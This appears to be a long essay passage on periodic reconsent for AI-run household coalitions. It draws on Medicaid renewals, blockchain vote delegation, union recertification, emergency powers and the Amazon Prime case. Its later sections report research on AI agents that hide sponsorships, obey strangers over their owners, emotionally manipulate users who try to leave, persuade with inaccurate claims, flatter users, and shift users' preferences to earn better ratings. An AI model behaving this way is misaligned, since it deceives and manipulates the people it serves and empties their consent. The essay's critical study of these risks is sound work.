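States renewed 61% of successful cases by checking eligibility against information they already held, which avoided much of the paperwork. North Carolina automated at least 90% of its renewals and removed fewer than 20% of the people it checked, while Texas automated 11% or less and removed more than half. The two states also differed in other ways, so automation may explain only part of the gap.

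An AI delegate could do something similar for a household by checking whether it still lives at the same address and still saves money through the coalition. But Medicaid officials needed to know whether people qualified, which records can often show. A coalition needs to know whether the household still agrees, and a household may want to leave even if it saves 300 dollars a year. The delegate could fill in the form and leave only the decision to its principal. If the delegate also made the decision, no household would be silent, but the coalition would no longer be getting consent from the people it serves.

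### Six-monthly confirmation on the Internet Computer

The Internet Computer, a blockchain network that runs software, already requires periodic confirmation from people who have delegated their votes. Holders of its tokens can lock them up in return for voting power and rewards. They can vote themselves or "follow" another voter, and the system then casts their vote the same way. Before this requirement, a holder could choose once whom to follow, or just keep the default, and collect rewards for years.

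At least once every six months, holders must now vote directly, choose whom to follow, or confirm their existing choices. Under the final design, discussed on the network's forum in *Periodic confirmation*, a holder's voting power begins to fall after six months without action. It reaches its minimum after seven months, and the system then clears the list of voters the holder follows. Holders keep their tokens throughout and can regain their voting power by confirming their choices.

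Holders first had to act by early March 2025. About halfway through the month-long decline in voting power, a forum user calculated that the total had dropped by 66 million out of roughly 494 million, or 13%. The rule therefore removed a substantial amount of inactive voting power, but the drop doesn't show how many of the holders would have kept the same delegation if they had noticed the deadline.

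The effect on the concentration of voting power was mixed. By the same user's figures, the share of the vote that went with DFINITY, the foundation that develops the network, rose from 94.5% to 97.1% on one type of decision and fell from 86% to 81.7% on another. A critic in *Redesign Periodic Followee Confirmation* predicted that the rule would make the network more centralised over time, because it takes votes and rewards away from inactive holders. Ending inactive memberships in a coalition could also give a small group more control if active members have different interests from inactive ones.

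Some holders also wanted the system to divide the rewards that inactive holders lose among active voters. The designers objected that active voters would then have less reason to encourage others to take part, and they left those rewards unpaid. The household coalition would face the same problem if it kept the deposits of lapsed members. If silence ended membership, 400 silent households would forfeit 500 dollars each, or 200,000 dollars in total. Each of the 480 households that renewed would receive about 417 dollars if the coalition divided this among them, which is more than a year's saving. They would gain by letting their neighbours forget to renew, so the coalition should return the deposits.

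The Internet Computer's rule also counts any direct vote as activity, even if the holder never reconsiders their delegations for other decisions. A coalition would weaken its sunset clause much more by counting ordinary use as renewal. Delegates buy electricity through the pool automatically, so no membership would lapse.

### How quickly a mistake can be undone

The ranking of the two rules changes if dropped households can easily rejoin. Suppose all 320 notice the lapse and rejoin within a month. Each loses one month's saving of 25 dollars, so the total loss falls from 96,000 to 8,000 dollars, half the cost of wrongly keeping 80 households for a year. When rejoining is this easy, ending membership is the cheaper rule if more than about 11% of households want to leave, compared with 60% if nobody can rejoin.

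Ending membership is cheaper only if nearly all the households return. If some rejoin within a month and the rest lose the full 300 dollars, at least 291 of the 320 must rejoin. The Massachusetts figures give little reason to expect that, since about a third of applicants went without free insurance when the programme required one more reply.

Households that the coalition wrongly keeps may also leave later. In the newspaper experiment, an unwilling subscriber had about a 15% chance of cancelling each month. At that rate, a household that wanted to leave would pay for an average of 5.7 months in a year and lose about $95.

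| What happens to silent households | Wrongly treated | Loss each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership ends for the year | 320 dropped | $300 | $96,000 |
| Membership ends, but all rejoin within a month | 320 dropped | $25 | $8,000 |
| Membership continues for the year | 80 kept | $200 | $16,000 |
| Membership continues, and 15% of the unwilling cancel each month | 80 kept | about $95 | about $7,600 |

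If both kinds of mistake are easy to correct, the two rules cost almost the same. The figures in the last row may be too optimistic, because these 80 households have already ignored one request and are probably less attentive than average. The figures also hold only if the coalition doesn't deliberately make cancelling difficult.

The reason for the silence matters too. In *When Consumers Do Not Make an Active Decision*, Ericson points out that people may fail to act because acting takes effort or for psychological reasons. Both keep people enrolled under automatic renewal, but they can lead to different results when renewal requires action. A household that finds the form tedious will still complete it to save 300 dollars, so the households that lapse for this reason are mostly ones with little to lose, while a household that forgets will lapse even if it would lose thousands.

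Ericson also describes a third possible default, switching silent customers to something else. When people in Massachusetts stopped paying their insurance premiums, the state's insurance exchange moved them to a free plan instead of ending their cover, and kept them on it until they cancelled or were no longer eligible. McIntyre, Shepard and Wagner report in *Can Automatic Retention Improve Health Insurance Market Outcomes?* that this switched 14% of consumers each year, and that those it retained tended to be healthy and cheap to insure.

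The household coalition could move silent members to a reduced membership. These members would keep the electricity price already agreed, but the coalition would return their deposits and could not sign new contracts for them. Suppose this cost 30 dollars a year for each silent household that wanted to stay and 50 dollars for each that wanted to leave. The total loss would be 13,600 dollars, less than under either basic rule if mistakes last all year. A single merged agent might be unable to offer this, since it would have to act differently for each group of members.

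### Grace periods and reminders

A grace period gives a household extra time after the deadline to renew without losing its place. The coalition can keep serving silent households during that time, or it can suspend their membership. If service continues for a month, households that answer late lose nothing, and the 80 that want to leave lose about 17 dollars each, or 1,300 dollars in total. But uninterrupted service gives nobody a reason to notice the deadline. Suspension costs each household that wants to stay as much as 25 dollars, but a higher electricity price may get its attention.

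The Internet Computer's gradual reduction lies between the two, since holders lose only part of their voting power at first. Gradual reduction suits votes and discounts better than insurance, because a household whose illness cover fell to half in the second week could face a large bill if somebody fell ill. Keeping full cover until the grace period ended would be safer for insurance.

A grace period also needs an end date that the coalition cannot move. Congress extended Section 702 twice in the spring of 2026 while it argued about renewal. If a coalition could likewise extend its grace period whenever too few households answered, silence would in practice continue membership, regardless of the rules.

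Reminders cost little, but they may not help much. Shepard and Wagner compare the 33% fall in Massachusetts with studies of milder measures, such as outreach and assistance, which changed health insurance enrolment by only 1 to 4 percentage points. If reminders raised the household coalition's response rate from 60% to 64% and silence ended membership, 288 households that wanted to stay would still lapse. The loss would fall by 9,600 dollars, which would easily cover the cost of the messages, but most of the loss would remain.

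A reminder may work better if it asks the recipient to decide something. Cyber Daily's *Australian AI agents need expiration dates, not just permissions*, an opinion article from August 2026, proposes an "authority lease" for AI agents used by companies, under which an agent's authority would end on a set date unless a named person renewed it. Five days before a 30-day lease ended, that person would have to say whether the agent still served its original purpose, whether it needed all its permissions, when people had needed to intervene, and what damage a mistake could do. The article reports no trial. Also, a company can assign an employee to answer, but a coalition cannot make a household reply. The message to a household could be shorter and state what the household saved last year, what the coalition plans to do next, and what will happen if the household doesn't answer.

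Households may also want different deadlines. In *Periodic Followee Confirmation Follow-Up*, an Internet Computer user proposed letting holders decide how long each delegation lasts, including indefinitely. A coalition could let members choose between, for example, six months and two years. An indefinite option would not protect members who chose it and later forgot, and the newspaper experiment suggests that at least a few people underestimate how likely they are to forget.

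### People who cannot answer

Some members are silent because they are in hospital, have lost access to their accounts or have died. A participant in *Periodic confirmation* asked how else the network could stop dead holders from voting through the people they had followed, and perhaps deciding a close vote. If silence continues membership, a coalition can count dead members as supporters for as long as their accounts stay open, and Jefferson's objection to rule by the dead applies almost literally.

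For a living person who cannot reply, ending the membership may be the worse mistake. A householder who spends the renewal month in hospital could lose illness insurance just when they need it. In Massachusetts, immigrants, who may face language barriers, and people with signs of an unstable address were also more likely to fail to reply. A reminder in the wrong language or sent to an old address would not help them.

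One remedy is to let each household name a trusted person who could postpone its deadline once, perhaps by three months, but not renew the membership for a full term. The delegate could request the same postponement if it had evidence that its principal was ill. This would protect the household without letting anyone else consent for it. If the householder had died, the membership would still end within a few months.

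Alternatively, the coalition could end a membership only after two missed renewals in a row. If each willing household had an independent 60% chance of answering each time, 320 of the 800 would miss the first renewal and 128 would miss both. The real number missing both would probably be higher, because a household that ignores one message is more likely to ignore the next. Those that wanted to leave but never answered would lose 200 dollars in the extra year.

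## Deciding who must renew and by what majority

A household's answer can settle only its own membership, or it can count as one vote in a ballot that binds everyone. The choice matters most when many members stay silent. If 600 of the 1,000 households answer and 480 of them say yes, renewal has 80% of the votes cast but the support of only 48% of members. The coalition therefore continues if the rule requires a majority of voters, but ends if it requires a majority of all members. If each household renews only for itself, the 480 stay and the coalition continues at about half its size.

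The designers must also decide whether the household has to answer in person or whether its delegate may answer for it.

### Renewing one member at a time

American company law once let each shareholder decide whether to renew their part in a voting trust. In a voting trust, shareholders hand their shares to a trustee, who votes them as a block, while the shareholders keep the dividends. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the first term could not exceed ten years, as the judge noted in *Adams v. Clearance Corporation*. The shareholders could then extend the trust for up to ten more years, but an extension bound only those who signed it. The others got their shares back and could vote them as they liked.

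Shareholders could sign an extension only in the last two years of the term, as Justice Quillen explained in a later Delaware case. Otherwise the founders could have signed several extensions on the first day, before anybody knew how the trustee would vote. A coalition with a one-year term could similarly refuse renewals before the eleventh month.

Delaware's judges enforced the limits strictly. In *Smith v. Biggs Boiler Works Co* (1951), the Delaware Court of Chancery recalled that it had invalidated one trust in 1937 because its term was eleven years instead of ten, and another in 1946 because the shareholders broke the rules on extensions. If the court had taken the gentler option of cutting the eleven-year trust back to ten, nobody would have risked anything by writing a longer term.

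Individual renewal protects anyone who doesn't sign, but those who do sign can still lose what they wanted. If a trustee votes 60% of a company's shares and the owners of a quarter of those shares decline to extend the trust, it is left with 45% and no longer controls the company. Similarly, if an electricity supplier gave a discount only to groups of 500 or more and just 480 households renewed, they would lose the discount. Each household could protect itself by agreeing to renew only if at least 499 others did.

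Delaware has since dropped the ten-year limit. The *2021 Delaware Code* has a rule on amending voting trusts in place of the old rule on extending them. Maryland removed its own limit in 1997, according to the Maryland State Archives' *Session Laws, 1997*. The D.C. Council's *Code of the District of Columbia* still has a limit, and lets some of the parties extend a trust without the rest. The repeals don't prove that expiry failed, because legislators may have thought that shareholders, who can pay for legal advice, could choose their own terms, which is less true of households.

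### One vote for everyone

A recognised union bargains for everyone in a group of employees, called a bargaining unit, including those who never wanted the union, so they can't each renew it separately. Since 2017, Iowa has required its public-sector unions to win a new vote before each contract expires. Under the state's rule, *Tallying and certification of results*, a majority of all employees in the unit must vote to keep the union.

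Most Iowa unions win their recertification elections. In the first large round, in October 2017, 436 units kept their union and 32 were due to lose it, Radio Iowa reported. LaborPress gave the total vote as 28,448 to 624, among 33,252 eligible employees. The Iowa Employment Appeal Board's *2024 Fall Recertification Election Debrief* (2025) lists 262 units that kept their union and 24 that lost it, but does not explain what happened in the other ten.

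| | Autumn 2017 | Autumn 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Units that kept their union | 436 of 468 (93%) | 262 of 296 (89%) |
| Turnout | 87% | 69% |
| Yes votes as a share of votes cast | 98% | 98% |

Different contracts expired in the two years, so the lower turnout doesn't show that employees had tired of voting.

Since nearly everyone who votes says yes, the main risk to a union is low turnout. In 2024 a Pottawattamie County unit voted 23 to 0 for its union but fell short because 23 was less than half of its 50 employees. A unit in the city of Ames fell short with a vote of 36 to 3 because it had 96 employees. More employees voted yes than no in at least eight of the units that missed the threshold. In at least six others nobody voted, including a unit of 42 sheriff's office employees, which suggests that those unions had little active support. Some units clearly rejected their unions, as in the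 city of Altoona, where 26 of 31 employees voted no and none voted yes.

Employees in Iowa can also remove a union between these elections, but they must first collect signed statements from 30% of the unit, according to the Iowa Employment Appeal Board. Recertification puts the work on the union instead, which is the change Jefferson wanted for laws. The union also pays for the election, and eight units lost their unions in autumn 2024 because nobody paid the fee.

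Wisconsin is stricter. Under a 2011 law known as Act 10, most public-sector unions must hold a vote every year and win the support of 51% of all eligible employees, according to *WTCS Recertification Elections* by WEAC, the state's largest teachers' union. A union must also apply and pay a fee in advance. For the spring 2025 election, the Wisconsin Employment Relations Commission (2025) had to receive the form and fee by 4:30 p.m. on 30 January.

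The commission's *Votes Cast as of 12:00PM April 28 in Annual Certification Election* (2025) lists a unit of 74 highway workers in Outagamie County. Twenty-eight voted, all in favor, but the union needed 38 yes votes. In the commission's 2026 list, support staff at Fox Valley Technical College voted 189 to 0 in a unit of 277, which was enough for certification. A certification rate calculated from these unit-by-unit results would exclude unions that never applied, and so would overstate how many survive.

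Union membership in Wisconsin fell sharply after Act 10, according to CBS News' *Wisconsin appeals court restores Act 10*. The drop can't be attributed to the yearly votes alone, because the law also restricted bargaining over pay and stopped employers from deducting union dues automatically.

Both states still require the votes, but Wisconsin may soon stop. A county judge struck down Act 10 in December 2024 and then suspended his own ruling (Johnson, 2026, *Wisconsin Supreme Court Will Hear Act 10 Lawsuit*). An appeals court overturned that ruling in July 2026. On 11 November the state's supreme court agreed to hear the case (Wisconsin Court System, 2026), and the unions' first brief is due on 11 December. Democrats, who take control of the legislature in January 2027, may repeal the law first, according to FOX6's *Wisconsin Act 10 faces double threat from Supreme Court, legislature*. Because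 the lawsuit concerns the law's exemption for police and firefighters, a ruling for the unions could end the yearly votes without settling whether a majority of all employees is a fair threshold.

### What each threshold protects and who can exploit it

If renewal requires only a majority of votes cast, the 400 households that didn't vote can't end a coalition that 480 have voted to keep. However, a small group can bind everyone when turnout is low. If only 100 households vote, 51 can commit all 1,000 to another term. A bloc with especially favourable prices would have good reason to vote.

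Requiring a majority of all members prevents this, but it counts every silent household as a no. In the example, 320 of the 400 silent households want to stay, so the coalition ends although 800 of its members want it to continue. Those 800 lose $240,000 a year between them, while the 200 that wanted to leave gain $40,000. With 600 voters, the coalition needs 501 yes votes, or 83.5% of those cast. Any 100 voters could then defeat renewal or demand better terms for supporting it.

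Opponents can also win by keeping turnout low. In Iowa the employer supplies the list of voters, so an employer that disliked the union could fail to send it. The state removed the incentive to do this by automatically recertifying the union if the employer doesn't upload the list, as happened for five units in the autumn of 2024. A coalition needs the opposite rule, because the company that runs it gains from renewal. If that company fails to send out the ballots, the coalition should end.

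An out-of-date membership list has a similar effect. If the household coalition kept last year's 80 leavers on its list, it would have 1,080 names and need 541 yes votes instead of 501. Scotland's 1979 referendum on creating its own assembly had a comparable problem. The proposal needed yes votes from 40% of the electorate, so officials had to adjust the register for people who had died or were listed twice. The proposal failed because the 51.6% of voters who said yes made up only 32.9% of the electorate.

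Some organisations set a quorum, a minimum turnout without which the vote doesn't count. This can make it risky to vote no. Suppose the household coalition needs a majority of votes cast and a turnout of at least 500. If 480 members vote to renew and 120 vote against, the coalition is renewed, but it would have ended if the 120 had stayed at home, because turnout would have been too low. Campaigners have used the tactic of staying at home in Italy, where a referendum to repeal a law needs a turnout of more than half the electorate. In 2005 Catholic leaders urged people not to vote on loosening the law on fertility treatment. Turnout was about 26%, so the law stayed in force.

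A minimum number of yes votes avoids that problem. The coalition could require more yes votes than no votes, plus yes votes from at least 40% of all members. The table compares the rules, assuming that silence ends membership when households renew individually.

| Rule | 480 yes, 120 no | 480 yes, and the 120 opponents stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| Each household renews for itself | 480 stay | 480 stay |
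| Majority of votes cast | Renewed for all | Renewed for all |
| Majority of all members | Ends | Ends |
| Majority of votes cast, with a turnout of at least 50% | Renewed for all | Ends |
| Majority of votes cast, with yes votes from at least 40% of members | Renewed for all | Renewed for all |

The 40% threshold is arbitrary, and whoever chooses it can favour one side. This does less harm if households that lose the vote can still leave, because the vote then decides only whether the coalition continues, and each household chooses whether to stay in it. A binding vote is hard to avoid for a merged agent or the shared battery, so the case for a higher threshold is stronger there.

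### When somebody else renews

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a US president who declares a national emergency can use special powers for a year. The emergency then ends unless the president renews it, so the person who holds the powers decides whether to keep them. More than 40 emergencies were in force in 2024, roughly half of all those declared under the act. Jimmy Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis, and presidents of both parties renewed it for more than four decades.

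As a check on the president, the act tells each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider ending an emergency, but for decades neither house held such a vote. In 2019 Congress did vote to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him. Ending an emergency against the president's will therefore takes two-thirds of both houses, although he can renew it with one signature.

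Many of these emergencies are the legal basis for economic sanctions that would end with them, so presidents may have sound reasons for renewing them. But the renewals are poor evidence of such reasons, because a president who only wanted to keep the powers would have signed the same notices.

American mutual funds separate the people who renew a management contract from the company that benefits from it. A fund pools savers' money and usually pays an outside company to manage it. Under the Investment Company Act of 1940, the management contract can run for up to two years at first. After that, the fund's board or its shareholders must approve it every year, and so must a majority of the directors who are independent of the manager.

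Thousands of these contracts come up for approval each year, and boards are known to have refused only a handful. In his letter to shareholders for 2002, the investor Warren Buffett complained that directors routinely rehired managers however badly they had performed. In 1997 the independent trustees of one fund did refuse, and replaced Louis Navellier's company with another manager. The shareholders rejected the replacement, Navellier's company returned, and the trustees had to defend themselves in court.

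The high renewal rate in that case may also have an innocent explanation. People often choose a fund because of its manager, and those who are unhappy can sell their shares, so the investors who remain may want the contract renewed. Directors can also use the yearly review to negotiate lower fees. But the management company usually sets up the fund and chooses its first directors, who may find it awkward to dismiss the company that appointed them. Making reviewers formally independent doesn't ensure that they will seriously consider refusing renewal.

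### A delegate that clicks "I agree"

The delegate in a household coalition is closer to the president than to the fund's board. Suppose a renewal request arrives and the delegate clicks "I agree" before anyone in the household has seen it. Camillia Rida, a trainee lawyer, explains in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (2025) that European law treats the agent as a means of expressing somebody's will, not as a party to the agreement. The other side can generally enforce the agreement only if the household gave the agent authority to agree, or if the other side had good reason to think it did. A coalition could rarely claim to have been misled, because its own records would show what the household had authorised.

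If a household's general consent to membership lasts a year, it doesn't authorise the delegate to renew for a second year unless it includes a power to renew. If that power has no limit, the delegate could renew the membership forever, and the expiry date would have no effect.

Authority to act for someone else also brings duties. American agency law requires agents to act solely in the interests of their principals, the people they act for, and an agent with several principals needs the informed consent of all of them. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that today's AI agents can't meet these duties. The company that trains the model, the company that hosts it and the developer of the agent all influence its behaviour, and the user can't see most of what they do. The usual penalties for disloyalty don't work either, because an AI agent has no money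 or reputation to lose.

They cite a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. In a separate study, an agent recognised that it should consult its owner before carrying out a stranger's request, but carried it out anyway. These findings show that a model can put somebody else's wishes ahead of its user's. A delegate might do the same if its provider earned a fee for every household that stayed, although neither finding shows that delegates would favour renewing a coalition.

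A delegate inside the coalition has a further conflict of interest. Other members' savings depend on its household staying, and their delegates can send it arguments and offers throughout the term. If the delegate has learned to cooperate, it may treat leaving as a breach of trust, even when its household would gain. The conflict is most direct for a merged agent, which would request a new mandate on the coalition's behalf and grant it on behalf of 1,000 households. Under ordinary agency law, it would need each household's informed consent to act on both sides.

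Human agents have conflicts of interest too, and the law allows many of them if the principal knows about the conflict and agrees. A household could likewise decide, with full information, that it trusts its delegate to renew. But the household must make that decision itself, because a delegate can't waive its own conflict.

### Standing instructions

A household may reasonably want to give its answer in advance. Rida treats renewing a subscription as a low-risk task that an agent can perform within limits the user sets, and some coalition memberships are similar. A household in 200 coalitions could avoid a lot of form-filling this way, and would be less likely to lose a useful membership by forgetting a deadline.

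A household might tell its delegate to renew as long as the household saves at least $150 a year and the coalition's powers stay the same. The delegate then applies the household's decision instead of guessing it. This partly answers Low and Duys's point that prediction alone gives an agent no authority.

As an invented example, suppose that 200 of the 400 silent households have left such an instruction, and that 160 of them want to stay and 40 want to leave. Thirty of the 40 are losing money, so the delegate lets their memberships end. The other ten save money but distrust the agent, and the delegate renews them by mistake. If silence otherwise ends membership, the coalition wrongly drops only the 160 households that want to stay but left no instruction, instead of 320. Including $200 for each mistaken renewal, the total loss falls from $96,000 to $50,000.

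Those ten households show the limits of the method, because a delegate that can check a price still can't tell from the accounts that its principal has stopped trusting the coalition. An instruction therefore needs its own end date. If it covers two renewals of a one-year membership, the household has to reconsider in person every three years.

It should also stop applying after any event that would end a term early, such as a wider mandate for the coalition. If the delegate is unsure whether a change matters, it should ask the household rather than renew. The household could have 30 days after each automatic renewal to cancel without losing its deposit.

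The legal and technical means for such limits are partly in place. Rida describes digital certificates under the European Union's updated identity rules that can specify what an agent may do, for how long, and how much it may spend. A certificate might allow a delegate to renew one named membership once, with a deposit of at most $500. The delegate's provider should not be able to fill in these terms for the household, or earn more if the household accepts them.

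Households must also be able to take the authority back. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, define a user's right to appoint an automated agent as limited in scope and revocable. They propose that platforms should have to accept any agent that meets set standards, including security and a record of its actions. Their argument rests on an economic model of commercial platforms, but it suggests a useful rule for coalitions. If a coalition lets a household's software give consent, it should also let the software refuse or withdraw it, without requiring a handwritten form.

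Collective votes need a stricter rule because one household's standing instruction can help bind its neighbours. If 300 of the 480 yes votes came from standing instructions, only 180 households would have considered the question this time. Those 300 votes could still commit all 1,000 households to another term, even if the coalition's prospects had worsened since households gave those instructions. The coalition could let standing instructions renew individual memberships but count only personal answers in votes that bind everyone. The 180 remaining yes votes would fall well short of the 40% minimum, so the coalition would have to persuade at least 220 more households to vote yes personally.

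## How a coalition can manufacture its own renewal

A coalition that counts only personal answers can still influence the people who give them. It communicates with its members throughout the term, mostly through delegates they rely on for other things, and usually runs the renewal. Some of that influence is harmless, because a coalition may keep its members by serving them well or giving them good reasons to stay.

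### Telling it apart from good service and honest persuasion

A coalition manufactures its renewal when the renewal results from its influence over the choice and not from the principals' informed judgement. Take the household with solar panels, which loses 200 dollars a year by staying. If it renews because the coalition offers it a better price and membership saves it money again, the coalition has earned the renewal through good service. If it renews because the coalition correctly explains that a planned change in tariffs will turn its loss into a saving, that is honest persuasion. The coalition has manufactured the renewal if the household renews because it gave up halfway through the cancellation form, or because its delegate told it, truthfully, that members save 300 dollars on average but didn't mention the household's own loss.

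One test is whether the household would have given the same answer if yes and no had been equally easy and it had known the relevant facts, including how the coalition was trying to influence it. People can disagree about which facts are relevant, and the test doesn't work well if the coalition has changed what the household wants.

Manufactured renewal can leave a household better off. If a household that saves 300 dollars a year through the coalition tries to leave in a moment of irritation but gives up because the form is too difficult, it keeps saving that money. But the coalition can no longer treat the renewal as evidence of consent, and a sunset clause is supposed to provide that evidence. Ordinary inertia also keeps households in, but without any effort by the coalition.

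### Making it hard to leave

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Amazon of using confusing screens to enrol people in Prime, its paid membership programme, without their knowledge, and of making cancellation complicated so that fewer people would cancel. Customers had to confirm on three pages that they wanted to leave, according to PBS, and Amazon's staff called the process "Iliad", after the Greek poem about the long siege of Troy. The FTC quoted internal documents in which employees called the promotion of subscriptions "a bit of a shady world".

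Amazon settled in September 2025, just after the trial had begun, agreeing to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and refund $1.5 billion to customers. It must also provide a clear button for declining Prime, make cancelling similar to signing up, and pay for an independent monitor (Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025)). Amazon said it had already made these changes, some of them years earlier. California Insider reported that it did not admit wrongdoing, and its spokesman said that the company and its executives had "always followed the law" (Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions* (2025)). Because of the settlement, no court decided after a full trial whether Amazon had kept customers in this way, or how many.

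Even a short series of pages could make a large difference. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 households want to leave, and three in eight of those who reach each page give up there. Then 125 get past the first page, 78 get past the second, and 49 get past the third and leave. The coalition keeps 951 households instead of 800, which raises its renewal rate from 80% to 95%. Although the coalition never refused to let anyone leave, the 151 households that gave up together lose about 30,000 dollars a year.

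A delegate can also obstruct people in conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user for four exchanges and then sent a scripted farewell, 200 times with each of six popular apps. In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies used emotional pressure, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the character would suffer. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental wellbeing, never used emotional pressure in its 200 replies.

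In an experiment with 1,161 adults, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work. Each participant chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
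|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Claim to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The hint kept people in the conversation by making them curious, and some of the other replies provoked angry answers. Enjoyment was not the reason people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave.

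The hint, which was the most effective reply, also did the least damage to the app's reputation. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the grabbed arm and 43 after the hint. A coalition that watched for complaints might therefore drop the crude tactics and keep the subtle one.

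These experiments measured how many extra minutes participants chatted with a character they had just met. None of them had to decide whether to cancel a contract, and a household that stays two minutes longer can still leave. But if its delegate answers "I want to leave the coalition" with a hint about an unclaimed rebate, the household may put off the decision. If silence counts as renewal, missing the deadline then commits it to another term.

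### Persuading people to stay

A coalition can also argue for its own renewal, and current AI systems are very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

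Across the first two studies, the AI systems shifted opinions by about 14 points more than the control conversation did, a larger shift than any group of people produced.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 |

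The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to 1,000 pounds. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's lead to the amount of information it gave. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims, and participants were poor at noticing false claims. If a household renews after hearing 37 claims about the coalition in 15 minutes, about the AI's average, its agreement is weak evidence that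 the claims were true.

The AI was also better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate part of a one-pound bonus to the charity Save the Children. It raised donations by 21 pence compared with the control group, while the fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared within about four and a half months. A coalition with a yearly term would therefore gain most by making its case just before the vote.

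These experiments provide little evidence about long relationships, because the people and the AI were strangers and nobody tested whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate. A household might trust a delegate that has handled its bills well for three years much more than a stranger. But the household also has those bills, so it can check claims about its savings more easily than claims about national policy.

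A delegate also knows a great deal about its principal, though it is uncertain how much this would help the delegate persuade them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results on tailoring messages to individuals. One study found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while a large 2025 experiment led by Hackenburg found only small effects.

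### Pleasing the principal

A delegate may also win renewal by being agreeable. People often like advice that confirms what they already think, so a household can be satisfied with bad advice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful forms of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic. The study used an AI model to flag conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that weren't their own, or hand over personal decisions to the assistant. The paper calls this "disempowerment potential" because a single conversation rarely reveals whether any harm followed.

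Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. A coalition that buys electricity would probably be near the low end of this range, while one that advises its members on family disputes or care for elderly parents would be nearer the high end.

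Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well below average when users had apparently acted against their own values, often because they already regretted what they had done. People may therefore penalise bad advice once they recognise it, but a household that never finds out what it is losing has no reason to do so.

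People choose whether to leave a rating, so these users may not be typical. The ratings also don't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. But the results are a reason not to treat high satisfaction as proof of informed consent. Suppose one delegate tells the household with solar panels that it was clever to join, while another asks whether membership still suits it. The first delegate may well get the better rating, and if the coalition uses ratings to choose between versions of its software, it will keep the version that praised the household.

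### Changing what people want

A coalition could go further and change its members' preferences until they want to renew. Stuart Russell and others warned that an AI system built to satisfy people's future preferences would gain by making those preferences easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues, 2024) later turned this idea into a mathematical model. Such models usually score each outcome with a fixed reward function, but in this one the score also depends on the person's state of mind at the time, which the system's actions can change.

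Their example is a system that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob objects at first, so the first step scores −100. Once he has changed, he likes what the system shows him, and each further step scores +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, the total after H steps is

−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

This is positive whenever H is greater than 2, so a system that maximises Bob's approval over three or more steps will convert him, even though he didn't want to be converted at the start.

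A milder version could happen in the household coalition. Suppose the coalition judges its delegates by monthly ratings. A delegate could discourage its household from comparing suppliers, which would annoy the household and lower the delegate's rating by 10 points in the first month. After that, the household would stop worrying about prices and give 2 extra points every month. The delegate would recover the lost points after six months and be 12 points ahead after a year. A coalition that chose its software by ratings over a whole term would favour this behaviour, while one that looked only a month ahead would not.

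Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases in which preferences can change only once. If influencing people would raise their long-run average ratings above any they would otherwise give, a system that maximises ratings over a long enough period will influence them. Shortening the period removes some of these incentives but can create others. For example, a system that maximises only immediate attention has more incentive to use clickbait, because the resulting loss of trust comes later.

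The model also raises a problem for periodic reconsent, because if a system has already changed what people want, asking them again may only record the change. Carroll and colleagues make this point about systems that regularly relearn their users' preferences, since Bob, once converted, would ask to stay as he is. Households that had lost interest in comparing prices could likewise renew their consent every year, sincerely and without any pressure at the time.

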